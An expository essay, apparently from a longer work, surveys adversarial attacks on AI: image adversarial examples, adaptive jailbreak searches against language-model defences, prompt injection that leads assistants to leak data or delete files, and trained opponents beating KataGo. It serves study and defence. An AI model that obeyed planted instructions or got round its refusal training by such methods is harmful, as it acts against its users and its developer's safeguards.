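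Real Go programs train a neural network on a limited number of games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) argue that self-play tends to find easily discovered exploits, but that some weakness must remain because Go is too complex to play perfectly. Nobody can compute a Go program's exploitability exactly, but if an adversary beats the program, its results give a lower bound.

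### Cycles in who beats whom

An adversary can beat a strong agent without being the stronger player overall. As evidence of this, Wang and colleagues look for non-transitivity, a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and the third player beats the adversary. An adversary that won through general skill should usually beat the third player too. Since it loses, its win over the victim probably depends on a weakness that the victim has and the third player lacks. The adversaries they trained against a Go program fit this pattern.

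A cycle does not prove that anyone set out to exploit the loser. Three players form one if the first always chooses rock, the second paper and the third scissors, even though none of them is targeting another. An adversary might also exploit a weakness without producing a cycle, if it plays well enough to beat everyone else too. Wang and colleagues also compare the computing time used by the adversary with that used by the victim, so that they don't count a program as an attack when it is only stronger because it trained for longer.

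Cycles can also disrupt self-play, since an agent that keeps learning to beat its latest version may return to an old strategy. Some researchers have argued that this should matter less at high levels of skill, because games such as Go become more transitive as players improve. The Go adversaries are evidence that large exceptions remain even at those levels.

### What an adversary needs

An adversary must be able to learn how the agent behaves. It might know the agent's rule, have a copy to run, or have watched enough earlier games. Wang and colleagues let their adversary evaluate the victim's neural network on any input without seeing its weights. They also kept the victim's policy frozen, so that a weakness the adversary found in training would still be there in the match. An agent that kept learning would be safer only if the adversary could not predict how it changed.

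The adversary, or whoever designs it, also has to find a strategy that uses this knowledge to make the agent lose. This is trivial against the alternating agent. In Go it takes a great deal of computation, because the adversary can know what the victim would do in any given position without knowing which positions lead it into a serious mistake.

Finally, the adversary must be able to influence the outcome. The opponent in the coin-matching game does this by choosing a coin, and the test-maker did it by choosing the questions. Someone who could predict everything a weather forecaster will say, but could not affect the weather, could not make her forecasts wrong.

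If a deterministic agent predicts each symbol only from the sequence so far, an opponent can work out the entire defeating sequence before play begins, because the opponent chooses every symbol the predictions depend on. A child who knew nothing about the agent could then read the sequence from a card and win every round. An observer who tested only the child would find no skill and might wrongly conclude that the agent was losing on purpose.

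A card of moves prepared in advance stops being reliable if the agent uses private randomness or responds to events the opponent could not foresee. The opponent then needs some skill during play and may still not win every round. Wang and colleagues' adversaries combine the two approaches by training beforehand and then consulting the victim's network while choosing their moves.

### Why the proof cannot identify the cause of a failure

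The diagonal argument proves that every deterministic agent has a sequence that defeats it, and that an opponent able to run the agent can find that sequence. An agent can therefore fail every time without wanting to fail. Mathematical results about how common bad sequences are do not establish how often real environments contain such an opponent, or whether anyone arranged the sequence that a particular agent faced. Belot proves that any given forecaster is miscalibrated on typical sequences, in a topological sense of "typical". Yet Dawid had shown that every forecaster who follows Bayes' rule gives probability zero to the sequences on which she is miscalibrated.

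## Adversarial examples: misclassification designed from outside

An image classifier is a program that picks what a picture shows from a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Unlike the opponent in the diagonal argument, someone attacking a classifier cannot decide what the right answer will be, since a picture of a cat still shows a cat after a slight change to its colours. No diagonal argument therefore guarantees that a good classifier has adversarial examples, and researchers had to find out by experiment.

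Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each picture, they looked for the smallest change that would make the classifier assign it to a wrong class of their choice. They succeeded with every picture they tried on every network they studied. One set of altered photographs looked unchanged to people, but AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled them all as ostriches.

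### How an attacker makes one

A classifier gives each class a probability, and its loss on a picture is high when it gives the right class a low probability. The loss is often the negative natural logarithm of that probability. For a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.1 if the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives "cat" a probability of 0.1. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, to lower the loss. An attacker tries to raise the loss by changing the picture while leaving the weights unchanged.

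A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each number, showing how fast the loss would change if that number increased. The procedure that computes slopes for the weights during training can also compute these.

The attacker then sets a limit, ε, on how far any value may move, and moves every value by that amount in the direction that raises the loss:

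x' = x + ε sign(∇x L(x, y))

Here y is the right class, L is the loss and ∇x L is its gradient. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this one-step method, which needs much less computation than the previous year's search.

Like the test-maker who selected questions, the attacker uses an answer key (y) and knowledge of how the victim responds (the gradient). An attacker who lacks the key can use the classifier's own answer to the unaltered picture, which is usually right if the classifier is good.

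One large step relies on slopes measured at the original picture, and these may change along the way. The iterated method takes smaller steps and measures the slopes again after each one:

x(0) = x

x(n+1) = Clip[x(n) + α sign(∇x L(x(n), y))]

The step size is α, and Clip keeps each value within ε of the original. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used this method with a limit of 8 colour levels and ten steps of one level each.

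Aleksander Madry and colleagues put the iterated attack inside the training process in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Their version of adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest loss under the most harmful permitted change:

minimize over weights: average of [maximum over permitted changes δ of L(x + δ, y)]

The attack approximately solves the inner problem, and ordinary training then adjusts the weights against the altered pictures it produces.

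### Random and optimized changes of the same size

Song and colleagues tested two standard network designs, ResNet and VGG, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, where random guessing would score 10 per cent. The table gives the accuracy of the undefended networks, with the limit measured in colour levels out of 255.

| Network and limit | Clean pictures | Random noise | One-step attack | Iterated attack |
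|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 2 | 92% | 92% | 33% | 10% |
| ResNet, 8 | 92% | 87% | 15% | 0% |
| ResNet, 16 | 92% | 76% | 11% | 0% |
| VGG, 2 | 89% | 89% | 60% | 44% |
| VGG, 8 | 89% | 88% | 46% | 2% |
| VGG, 16 | 89% | 80% | 30% | 0% |

With a limit of 8, random noise lowered ResNet's accuracy from 92% to 87%, and the iterated attack lowered it to zero. The zero was not due to luck, since someone guessing at random would get even 100 such pictures all wrong only about once in 38,000 attempts.

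Random noise and the attack are tested with the same classifier, pictures and limit, but only the attack uses information about the classifier and the right answers. The 87-point gap between them therefore measures what the attacker adds by choosing the direction of the change. The 5 points lost to random noise measure the classifier's general sensitivity to disturbance.

Random noise with a limit of 8 changes a picture less than the one-step attack with the same limit. The noise picks every whole number from -8 to 8 equally often, so it changes colour values by only about 4 levels on average, whereas the attack changes nearly every value by the full 8. A fairer comparison uses noise with a limit of 16, which changes values by about 8 levels on average. ResNet still scored 76 per cent on pictures with that noise, against 15 per cent under the one-step attack.

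Szegedy and colleagues had found an even larger contrast with handwritten digits. Optimized changes with a typical size of 0.06, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hard for people to read, but the classifier still got 51 per cent right. In the experiments in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023), random changes also had to be much larger than adversarial ones to cause an error.

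Being unusual is not enough to make a picture fool a classifier. Song and colleagues used a second network to estimate how probable a picture is, given the training pictures. It assigned low probabilities to both the adversarial examples and the pictures with random noise, but the classifier got most of the noisy pictures right.

The gap depends on the classifier as well as the attacker. Song and colleagues also tested a ResNet adversarially trained with the iterated method. With a limit of 8, it scored 87 per cent on clean pictures, 87 per cent with random noise and 32 per cent under the iterated attack. The same attack method now produced a gap of 55 points, so such a figure measures an attacker's contribution against one particular classifier.

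With a limit of 2, the iterated attack reduced ResNet's accuracy to 10 per cent, the chance level. An observer who saw only that score might conclude that the network could not classify the pictures, although it would have got 92 per cent of them right without the attack. An adversary with limited power can make a capable agent look incapable, just as malingerers can make themselves look incapable by answering at random.

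A two-class model from Goodfellow and colleagues comes closest to Yudkowsky's person who is always wrong. It only added up weighted pixel values to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6 per cent. A one-step attack raised the error rate to 99 per cent, although the model was not trying to fail.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the weakness with arithmetic. If a model's score for a class is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the weights have an average size of m, then changing every value by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by εmn. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is only εm√n. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the attacker's change moves the score about 55 times as far as a random one.

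They argued that neural networks have this problem because they behave much like weighted sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption by tracing how a network's output changes between a picture and its adversarial version. If the network were linear between them, the output would change at a constant rate. The researchers found that the rate changed many times, and more often in the direction of the attack than in random directions. This is evidence against the claim that the network is linear around each picture, but not against the more general point that random changes tend to cancel and chosen ones do not.

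The same arithmetic explains why training on random noise gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier misclassified 89.4 per cent of one-step adversarial examples. Training on two kinds of random noise left the error rate at 86.2 and 90.4 per cent. Training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9 per cent.

### Patterns that predict the class but that people do not use

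*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the harmful directions exist in accurate classifiers because the classifiers respond to real patterns in the data. These "non-robust features" help to predict the class of ordinary pictures, but people do not notice them and a small change can reverse them. Before then, most researchers had treated the harmful directions as flaws of the network, perhaps accidents of training on a limited number of pictures.

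To test this, the researchers picked a random class for each CIFAR-10 training picture, changed the picture slightly so that an ordinary classifier would assign it to that class, and labelled it with that class. Most of these pictures would look mislabelled to a person. The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels. It scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training. If the changes had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second should have learned almost nothing from them.

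In a stricter second version, the researchers matched every class with a fixed wrong one, so that every cat might be labelled "dog". A network that learned from what people see would call new cats dogs and score close to zero, but the trained network scored 43.7 per cent. Gabriel Goh showed that some visible information had leaked into the random version and could account for a small part of its result. Leakage can't explain the second result, because there it would have lowered the score.

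The account also helps to explain transfer, which is when an adversarial example made for one network fools another. Networks that rely on the same patterns can be fooled by the same changes. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen transfer between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures and found that ordinary adversarial examples transferred most often to the designs that learned most from those pictures.

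But some adversarial examples do seem to exploit flaws. Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that do not transfer, and from which a new network cannot learn to classify ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one cause. Their account may also draw too sharp a line between features that people use and features that people don't. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that some non-robust features look meaningless alone but are linked to patterns that people recognise, while others are accidents of the dataset.

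### Interference between overlapping features

A more recent account looks at how a network stores what it has learned. In this account, a feature such as "has fur" corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. A network with 20 internal dimensions has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent 100 features if it lets the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If a(i) is the strength of feature i and v(i) is its direction, the network's reading of feature j is

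a(j) + sum over the other features i of a(i) × [v(j) · v(i)]

The second term is interference. It is small for an ordinary picture, which contains few features at once, but an attacker can switch on many features slightly. Fifty features, each with a strength of 0.2 and an overlap of 0.1 with feature j, together contribute 1, as much as if feature j itself were fully present.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 internal dimensions. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it directly. In the last layer they examined, iterated attacks activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did. They conclude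 that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, but they cannot tell how much it contributes.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks to decide which of several groups of numbers has the largest total, so they could compute the right answer after any change to the numbers. When a network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer dimensions, the attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched the directions calculated from the overlaps between features. Attacks transferred between networks 98 per cent of the time when the training data forced the networks into similar arrangements of features, and 5 per cent of the time when it left the arrangement free.

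The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues gave a classifier for the ten CIFAR-10 classes a two-dimensional bottleneck, and the overlaps then predicted the attacks' side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation was 0.16. The two-dimensional classifier was also only 59 per cent accurate on clean pictures, against 89 per cent for the ten-dimensional one. Large classifiers may be more compressed than the ten-dimensional one, since some distinguish 1,000 classes using about 500 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

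### Where each account puts the fault

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes the original dispute as whether adversarial examples are bugs in the model or features of the data. If they exploit quirks of one network, the fault lies in that network, and a better-trained one might not have it. If they exploit non-robust features, the network has learned what its data and training objective rewarded, and the fault lies in rewarding only accuracy while expecting the network to rely on the same features people do. If superposition causes them, the fault is again in the model, but it results from storing many features in limited space, and removing it could mean giving up some of the network's capacity.

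The accounts are compatible, since an attacker will use whichever weakness takes the smallest change. In each, the classifier processes the altered picture exactly as it does any other, and the attacker has chosen that picture for the answer it will produce, so none of the accounts suggests that the classifier aims to be wrong.

On the features account, though, the attacker reverses some of the same patterns that make the classifier accurate on ordinary pictures. So even when a failing agent's competence contributes to its failure, that does not show that the agent is using the competence to fail.

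### Adaptive attacks on language models

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests. In a jailbreak, a user looks for wording that gets past this training and makes the model do something against its developer's intent, such as give harmful information. If the jailbreak works, the developer counts the model's response as a failure, although the user got what she asked for.

Finding such wordings is harder than altering a picture because an attacker cannot change a word slightly, and replacing one can change the model's behaviour unpredictably. Methods that follow the gradient are therefore less reliable. Attackers can instead train another model to write the text, search automatically through many variants, or ask people to write it.

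Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used all of these methods against 12 published defences. Their attacks were adaptive, meaning designed with the particular defence in mind, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The developers had mostly tested against fixed lists of known attacks, or against general-purpose searches with little computing time. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together found successful attacks in every scenario.

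Two of the defences used special markings or repetition to make the user's request stand out. Against them, the success rates of a fixed set of known attacks were as low as 1 per cent, but an adaptive search raised the rates above 95 per cent. This gap resembles the one between random noise and an optimized change, because it measures what an attacker gains by studying this victim. The measure is less exact here because people had designed the known attacks to work on earlier models, and free text has no chance level. The researchers allowed their attacks a lot of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, so their figures do not estimate how often an ordinary user would meet a successful attack.

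One response is to include the attacker in training, as Madry and colleagues did for images. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, report that leading language models are still far from robust to adaptive attacks. They train an attacking model and a defending model together, so that each adapts to the other. They found that if they rewarded the attacker for every bad answer, it could succeed by making the defender produce gibberish. Instead, they reward it for getting the defender to answer harmful requests and deflect harmless ones, so it has to make the defender misjudge the request. In experiments on two fairly small models, with seven and eight billion parameters, they report better resistance to strong adaptive attacks than earlier defended models showed.

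### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, a third party puts text where an AI assistant will read it while working for a user, for instance on a web page or in an email. The text can cause the assistant to do something the user did not want, such as sending her private data to a stranger, deleting her files or writing to people without her permission. The two defences that relied on markings and repetition were mainly meant to prevent this.

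An assistant misled by text that an attacker has planted can look more deliberate in its failure than a fooled classifier does. The classifier might label a cat as a truck, but the assistant may plan several steps, use its tools correctly and complete the attacker's task without a mistake. Someone who saw only the user's request and the assistant's actions could reasonably suspect the assistant of working against the user, until they read the planted text.

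The attacker may also need less skill than the failure displays. To alter a picture, an attacker has to compute whether to raise or lower each of thousands of colour values, and the classifier just responds as usual. But in a prompt injection, the attacker has to get an instruction accepted, and the assistant then works out how to carry it out. The attacker supplies the goal, and the assistant supplies much of the skill that causes the harm. An observer who has established that the skill came from the failing agent therefore still has to find out where the goal came from.

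## Opponents trained to beat one particular agent

An adversarial policy is a way of playing, found by training against one victim, that beats that victim using only legal moves. Someone who makes an adversarial example or a prompt injection writes part of the victim's input directly, which an opponent in a game usually can't do. A pedestrian in front of a self-driving car is limited in the same way. The pedestrian can affect what the car's camera records by walking or lying down, but can't recolour chosen pixels.

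Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, showed that such policies exist for simulated robots. In one game, a humanlike runner tries to cross a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. In another, a kicker shoots at a goal while a goalkeeper defends it. The researchers also used sumo matches, which a robot wins by staying on its feet until its opponent falls. Each robot receives the positions, speeds and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

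### A frozen victim becomes part of the environment

Other researchers had already trained the victims by self-play for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the victims' policies and trained an adversary against each one for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as long as the victim had trained. The adversary received a reward for winning and a penalty for losing or drawing. It could play the victim as often as needed, but had no access to the victim's network.

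Freezing the victim turns a contest between two players into a problem for one. Let s be the current state of the game, a the adversary's action and b the victim's action. If the victim picks b with probability π(b | s), then the probability that the adversary's action leads to a new state s' is

P(s' | s, a) = sum over b of π(b | s) × T(s' | s, a, b)

T stands for the rules and physics of the game. Since π never changes, the right-hand side depends only on s and a, so the adversary can treat the victim as part of the environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning then searches for the best way to act in that environment, which is a best response to the victim.

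In the running game, a normally trained blocker beat the runner 47 per cent of the time. The adversary won 86 per cent of games without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The victim had never met an opponent on the ground, but strange behaviour alone was not enough to make it fail, just as noise alone is not enough to make an image classifier fail. A blocker that moved at random, or didn't move at all, won less than 1 per cent of games. When the researchers recorded the internal activity of the victims' networks, they found that the adversary caused the most unusual activity, with the random opponent close behind.

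The method worked less well in sumo, where an adversary that lay down would lose at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 per cent of matches. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of matches, less often than normal opponents did.

### What happened when the victim could not see

Gleave and colleagues then replaced the victim's information about its opponent's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game. This "masked" runner could not see its opponent but otherwise had the same policy, and it faced the same blockers.

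| Blocker | Wins against a runner that sees it | Wins against a masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | at most 1% |

Without sight, the runner did worse against the normal blocker, as expected, but against the adversary it went from losing 86 per cent of games to winning 99 per cent.

The adversary's movements can affect the runner by blocking its path or by changing its observations. Masking removes only the second effect. If the adversary had been winning by obstruction, the masked runner would still have lost, probably more often. It would also have kept losing if it had lacked the skill to get past a body on the ground. The failure therefore depended on how the runner's policy responded to information about the adversary's posture.

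The result also counts against the idea that the runner's goal was to lose, since a runner with that goal could still lose blindfolded by lying down. A runner deliberately trained to fall whenever it saw a particular posture could show the same pattern, but these victims were trained through ordinary self-play.

The runner's policy could do worse with more information, whereas an ideal reasoner never expects to, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims would be more vulnerable when an adversary controlled more of the numbers they observed. The opponent's joint positions supply 24 numbers in sumo between humanlike robots and 15 in sumo between four-legged "ants", and the adversaries did much worse against the ants. That fits the way small changes add up in image classifiers, although a four-legged body may also just be harder to topple.

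Further training protected the runner against the adversary it had already faced. When it trained against that adversary alone, the adversary's win rate fell from 87 per cent to around 10, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Training against both gave similar protection with less loss of that ability. New adversaries trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first had, but they did so by lying where the runner would trip over them. Retraining may therefore have removed the weakness that the masking experiment found, while leaving the runner open to a more ordinary kind of defeat.

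Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied adversaries that can affect the victim only through what it observes of them. They found that policies trained by deep reinforcement learning were vulnerable even in fairly simple settings. The attacks also transferred between victims, so an attacker might be able to train an adversary without access to the agent that adversary will face.

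### How KataGo chooses a move

The simulated robots were not especially good at running or wrestling, so their weaknesses might have been signs of a mediocre policy. Wang and colleagues chose a much harder target, KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each player tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in succession.

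KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability of being the right one to play, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Playing without search means choosing a move directly from the policy output.

With search, KataGo explores possible continuations before it moves. It builds a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board and adding one position at a time. To decide where to add the next, it follows the tree downwards, and on its own turns it takes the move c with the highest value of

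V(c) + α × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average estimated result of the positions explored so far after move c, and P(c) is the probability the policy output gives to that move. N is the number of positions explored below the current one, n(c) is the number explored after c, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates as promising but the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same formula in reverse and follows the moves that look worst for KataGo. After the search, KataGo plays one of the moves it explored most.

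Each addition to the tree is a visit, and more visits per move make KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search, overtakes the best humans by about 128 visits per move, and is far stronger than them at 4,096. These estimates link results from matches between several programs and assume that strength is transitive, which does not hold for the adversaries.

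KataGo learned by self-play. Its policy output learned to predict which move the search would choose, and its value output learned to predict who would win.

### How the researchers trained an adversary against it

Other researchers had made KataGo play badly by adding two well-chosen moves to a game. Wang and colleagues object that this gives the attacker too much power, because KataGo would have had to choose one of those moves itself, and an attacker who could dictate its moves could make it resign. The adversaries that Wang and colleagues trained could only place stones or pass.

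They adapted KataGo's training method in three ways. First, the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and learned only from positions where it was the one to move. Learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

Second, they changed the search. The adversary explored its own moves in the usual way, but it picked each of the victim's replies at random, according to the probabilities given by KataGo's policy network.

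The second change lets the search find traps. Suppose a move loses if the opponent replies at one particular point and wins otherwise. A normal search rejects the move because it assumes that a good opponent will find that reply. But if KataGo's network gives the reply a probability of 5 per cent, the adversary's search gives the move a 95 per cent chance of winning. The search therefore favours positions where this victim makes mistakes, even if a weaker player would not make them.

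This model of the victim is exact when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates KataGo's skill when it searches. The researchers also tried simulating KataGo's full search at each of its turns. This multiplies the compute required by the number of visits KataGo uses, so they mainly used the simpler model.

Third, they used a curriculum, a sequence of opponents of increasing strength. The adversary's network started with random weights, partly so that it would explore unusual strategies instead of learning to play like KataGo. A random player loses every game to the full program and learns little about how to win, so they started with an early saved version of KataGo and moved to a later one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. In the second of their two attacks, after reaching the final version, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

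### The passing attack

The first adversary exploited how a game of Go ends. When people finish a game, they agree on which stray stones could not have avoided capture and remove them before counting. Computer rules avoid the need for agreement by giving each player a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point in areas that border only on their stones.

The adversary secured one corner of the board and scattered stones through the rest, where KataGo was much stronger. KataGo could have captured those stones, but it passed as if it had already won. The adversary passed too, which ended the game. The adversary's corner counted in full, but the large area around KataGo's stones didn't count because the scattered stones were still there.

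Without search, KataGo lost 99.9 per cent of games to this adversary. In a sample of 250 games, it passed too early in 247 and lost all of them. It won the other three, in which it didn't pass.

Some observers suspected that KataGo was playing by human rules, under which it would have won. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its options for human-style play, and that it had trained on the computer rules used in these games at least as often as on any other set. Its input also specified which rules were in force. The loss was therefore a real failure under the rules KataGo was playing by, though people watching might reasonably have thought it was ahead.

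To confirm the cause, the researchers prevented KataGo from passing while it still had legal moves outside its own secure territory. In one test, the patched program won all 1,000 games against the same adversary. Like the mask in the running game, the patch removes one suspected cause of the failure and leaves the adversary unchanged.

The patch also introduced a new weakness. In some positions, whoever moves first in a certain area loses stones there, so both players should pass, but the patched KataGo often could not pass. Another adversary learned to set up such positions. It consistently beat the patched program and lost to the original.

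The passing attack works mainly when KataGo plays without search. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary won only 15 per cent of games with its own standard search, and at 32 visits it could no longer win.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary against the patched KataGo, and this adversary found another way to win, which they call the cyclic attack.

The adversary first builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo could still save the ring at this stage, but it plays elsewhere while the adversary gradually fills the empty points next to the ring. When none are left, the adversary captures the whole ring and takes over much of the area it enclosed.

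According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo passes up many chances to save the group. In one sample game on the site's *Cyclic attack* page, the adversary captured 68 stones and KataGo captured 6. The ring needs space, and the adversary builds it only on boards of at least 12 by 12 lines, which are also the only sizes on which it wins.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
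|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

If the players had been evenly matched, the probability of KataGo losing all 1,048 games in the first row would have been about 3 x 10^-316. The original program does no better than the patched one, so the attack doesn't depend on a fault that the patch introduced.

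More search helps KataGo. The last two win rates each come from fifty games, so they are uncertain by roughly plus or minus ten to fifteen percentage points, but the drop from 97.3 per cent is too large to be explained by chance. KataGo still lost most of its games at ten million visits, a setting at which a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. To finish in a reasonable time, the researchers had to run that search on 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken play for a given number of visits.

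The adversary loses by a wide margin when its attack fails. In the eight games the site shows at ten million visits, it won six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5, on a board with 361 points. It loses so heavily because it sacrifices almost everything else for the chance to capture the ring, which is also why human amateurs can beat it.

### What the attacks cost and how specific they were

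Wang and colleagues checked that the adversaries had not simply used more computation in training than KataGo, measuring it in days of work by one V100, a type of graphics processor.

| Program | V100 days of training | Share of KataGo's total | Training games |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | at least 15,881 | 100% | 56.6 million |
| Cyclic adversary | 2,223 | 14% | 1.01 million |
| Passing adversary | 20.4 | 0.13% | 92,000 |

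The 14 per cent is an upper estimate because the figure for KataGo's computing is a minimum. Much of the adversary's computing went to running KataGo's search in the later stages of the curriculum. An earlier version of the cyclic adversary, trained with 7.6 per cent as much computing as KataGo, won 94 per cent of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

The trained adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits per move. More search did not make it stronger and may have made it weaker. If it had won by out-calculating KataGo, more search should have kept helping, so its advantage probably came from what it had learned about KataGo in training.

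The adversaries were also tuned to particular versions of KataGo. As the passing adversary trained against the final version, its win rate against a weaker, earlier version fell to about 22 per cent, even though it was winning nearly every game against the final version.

Without search, that earlier version lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random and passed whenever passing would win. This opponent had no training and almost no skill, though it needed to know the score. The researchers also designed their simple attacks after watching their trained adversary play. Still, the result shows that a competent agent can fail every time against an opponent that nobody has optimized against it, if the opponent happens to lead it into a serious mistake. With the passing patch, the earlier version no longer lost to random play.

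Simple attacks were much less effective against the final version. The best of them, which placed stones at random around the edge of the board, won 45 per cent of games when KataGo played Black without search. None worked well once KataGo used at least four visits per move, or against the patched version at any setting. The trained cyclic adversary had therefore found a weakness that odd play alone would not have exposed.

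### AlphaZero and a poker program

In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) independently developed a similar attack. They trained an opponent to approximate a best response to an agent in order to estimate how exploitable that agent is.

They first checked the method on games small enough for a computer to find the exact best response, which is not possible in Go. In seven such games, the trained opponent played against policies fairly close to optimal and earned between 94.9 and 99.9 per cent of what a perfect opponent would have.

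The Go victims were two replicas of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo builds on. The replicas differed only in how the value network had learned to predict results. The stronger replica, which won about 77 per cent of their head-to-head games, was easier to exploit. The trained opponent won about 40 per cent of its games against it, but only about 20 per cent against the weaker one.

Those win rates came from training directly against AlphaZero at 800 simulations per move. When Timbers and colleagues instead started training at one simulation and raised the number to 800 in stages, they reported win rates of around 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues read the published chart as showing a win rate of 90 per cent against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent at 800 simulations. On either reading, AlphaZero was much more exploitable than the earlier attempts had suggested. An adversary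 may fail to beat an agent only because the adversary was poorly trained.

It is less certain that this victim was superhuman. Wang and colleagues compared it with other programs and human players. Their estimates for AlphaZero at 800 visits range from the level of a top-300 human player to slightly better than the best human.

Timbers and colleagues also trained an opponent against a reproduction of Slumbot, a strong program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker. The opponent won an average of 1.26 big blinds per hand, where a big blind is the larger of two forced bets made before the cards are dealt. The smaller is half as much, and the players take turns posting each, so Slumbot would have lost only 0.75 big blinds per hand on average by folding every hand. An earlier, hand-designed attack, limited to checking or calling in the first two rounds of betting, had won 4.02 big blinds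 per hand from the original Slumbot, so the trained opponent was probably still far from the worst that Slumbot could face.

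## What the defeated Go programs reveal about their own aims and weaknesses

KataGo's losses to the cyclic adversary look much like deliberate losses, because a program of superhuman strength kept missing moves that a beginner would find. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones at any point before move 189. They think that even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, judge that an amateur who took over at the right moment could prevent such losses virtually every time.

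KataGo was unlikely to be losing deliberately, because its training rewarded winning. Its games and its network also provide evidence about whether it was.

### KataGo's estimates of its own chances

In games KataGo lost to the cyclic adversary, its value output typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the adversary captured the ring. In some games, the estimate swung wildly before it settled at a loss. If KataGo had been deliberately letting the adversary take the ring, its estimate should have fallen much earlier, when it played elsewhere and left the ring in danger.

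This argument works only if the estimate reflects the program's actual prediction. One reason to trust it is that KataGo's search favours moves with high estimates, whereas a program using the same search to lose would favour moves with low ones.

KataGo learned from self-play to estimate its chance of winning, so its estimates predict how a game would end against a copy of itself. A program that tried to beat its copies but wanted to lose to one particular opponent could show a 99 per cent chance of winning until the end of a game it meant to lose. KataGo's training gave it no reason to develop such a preference, but the estimates alone can't rule it out.

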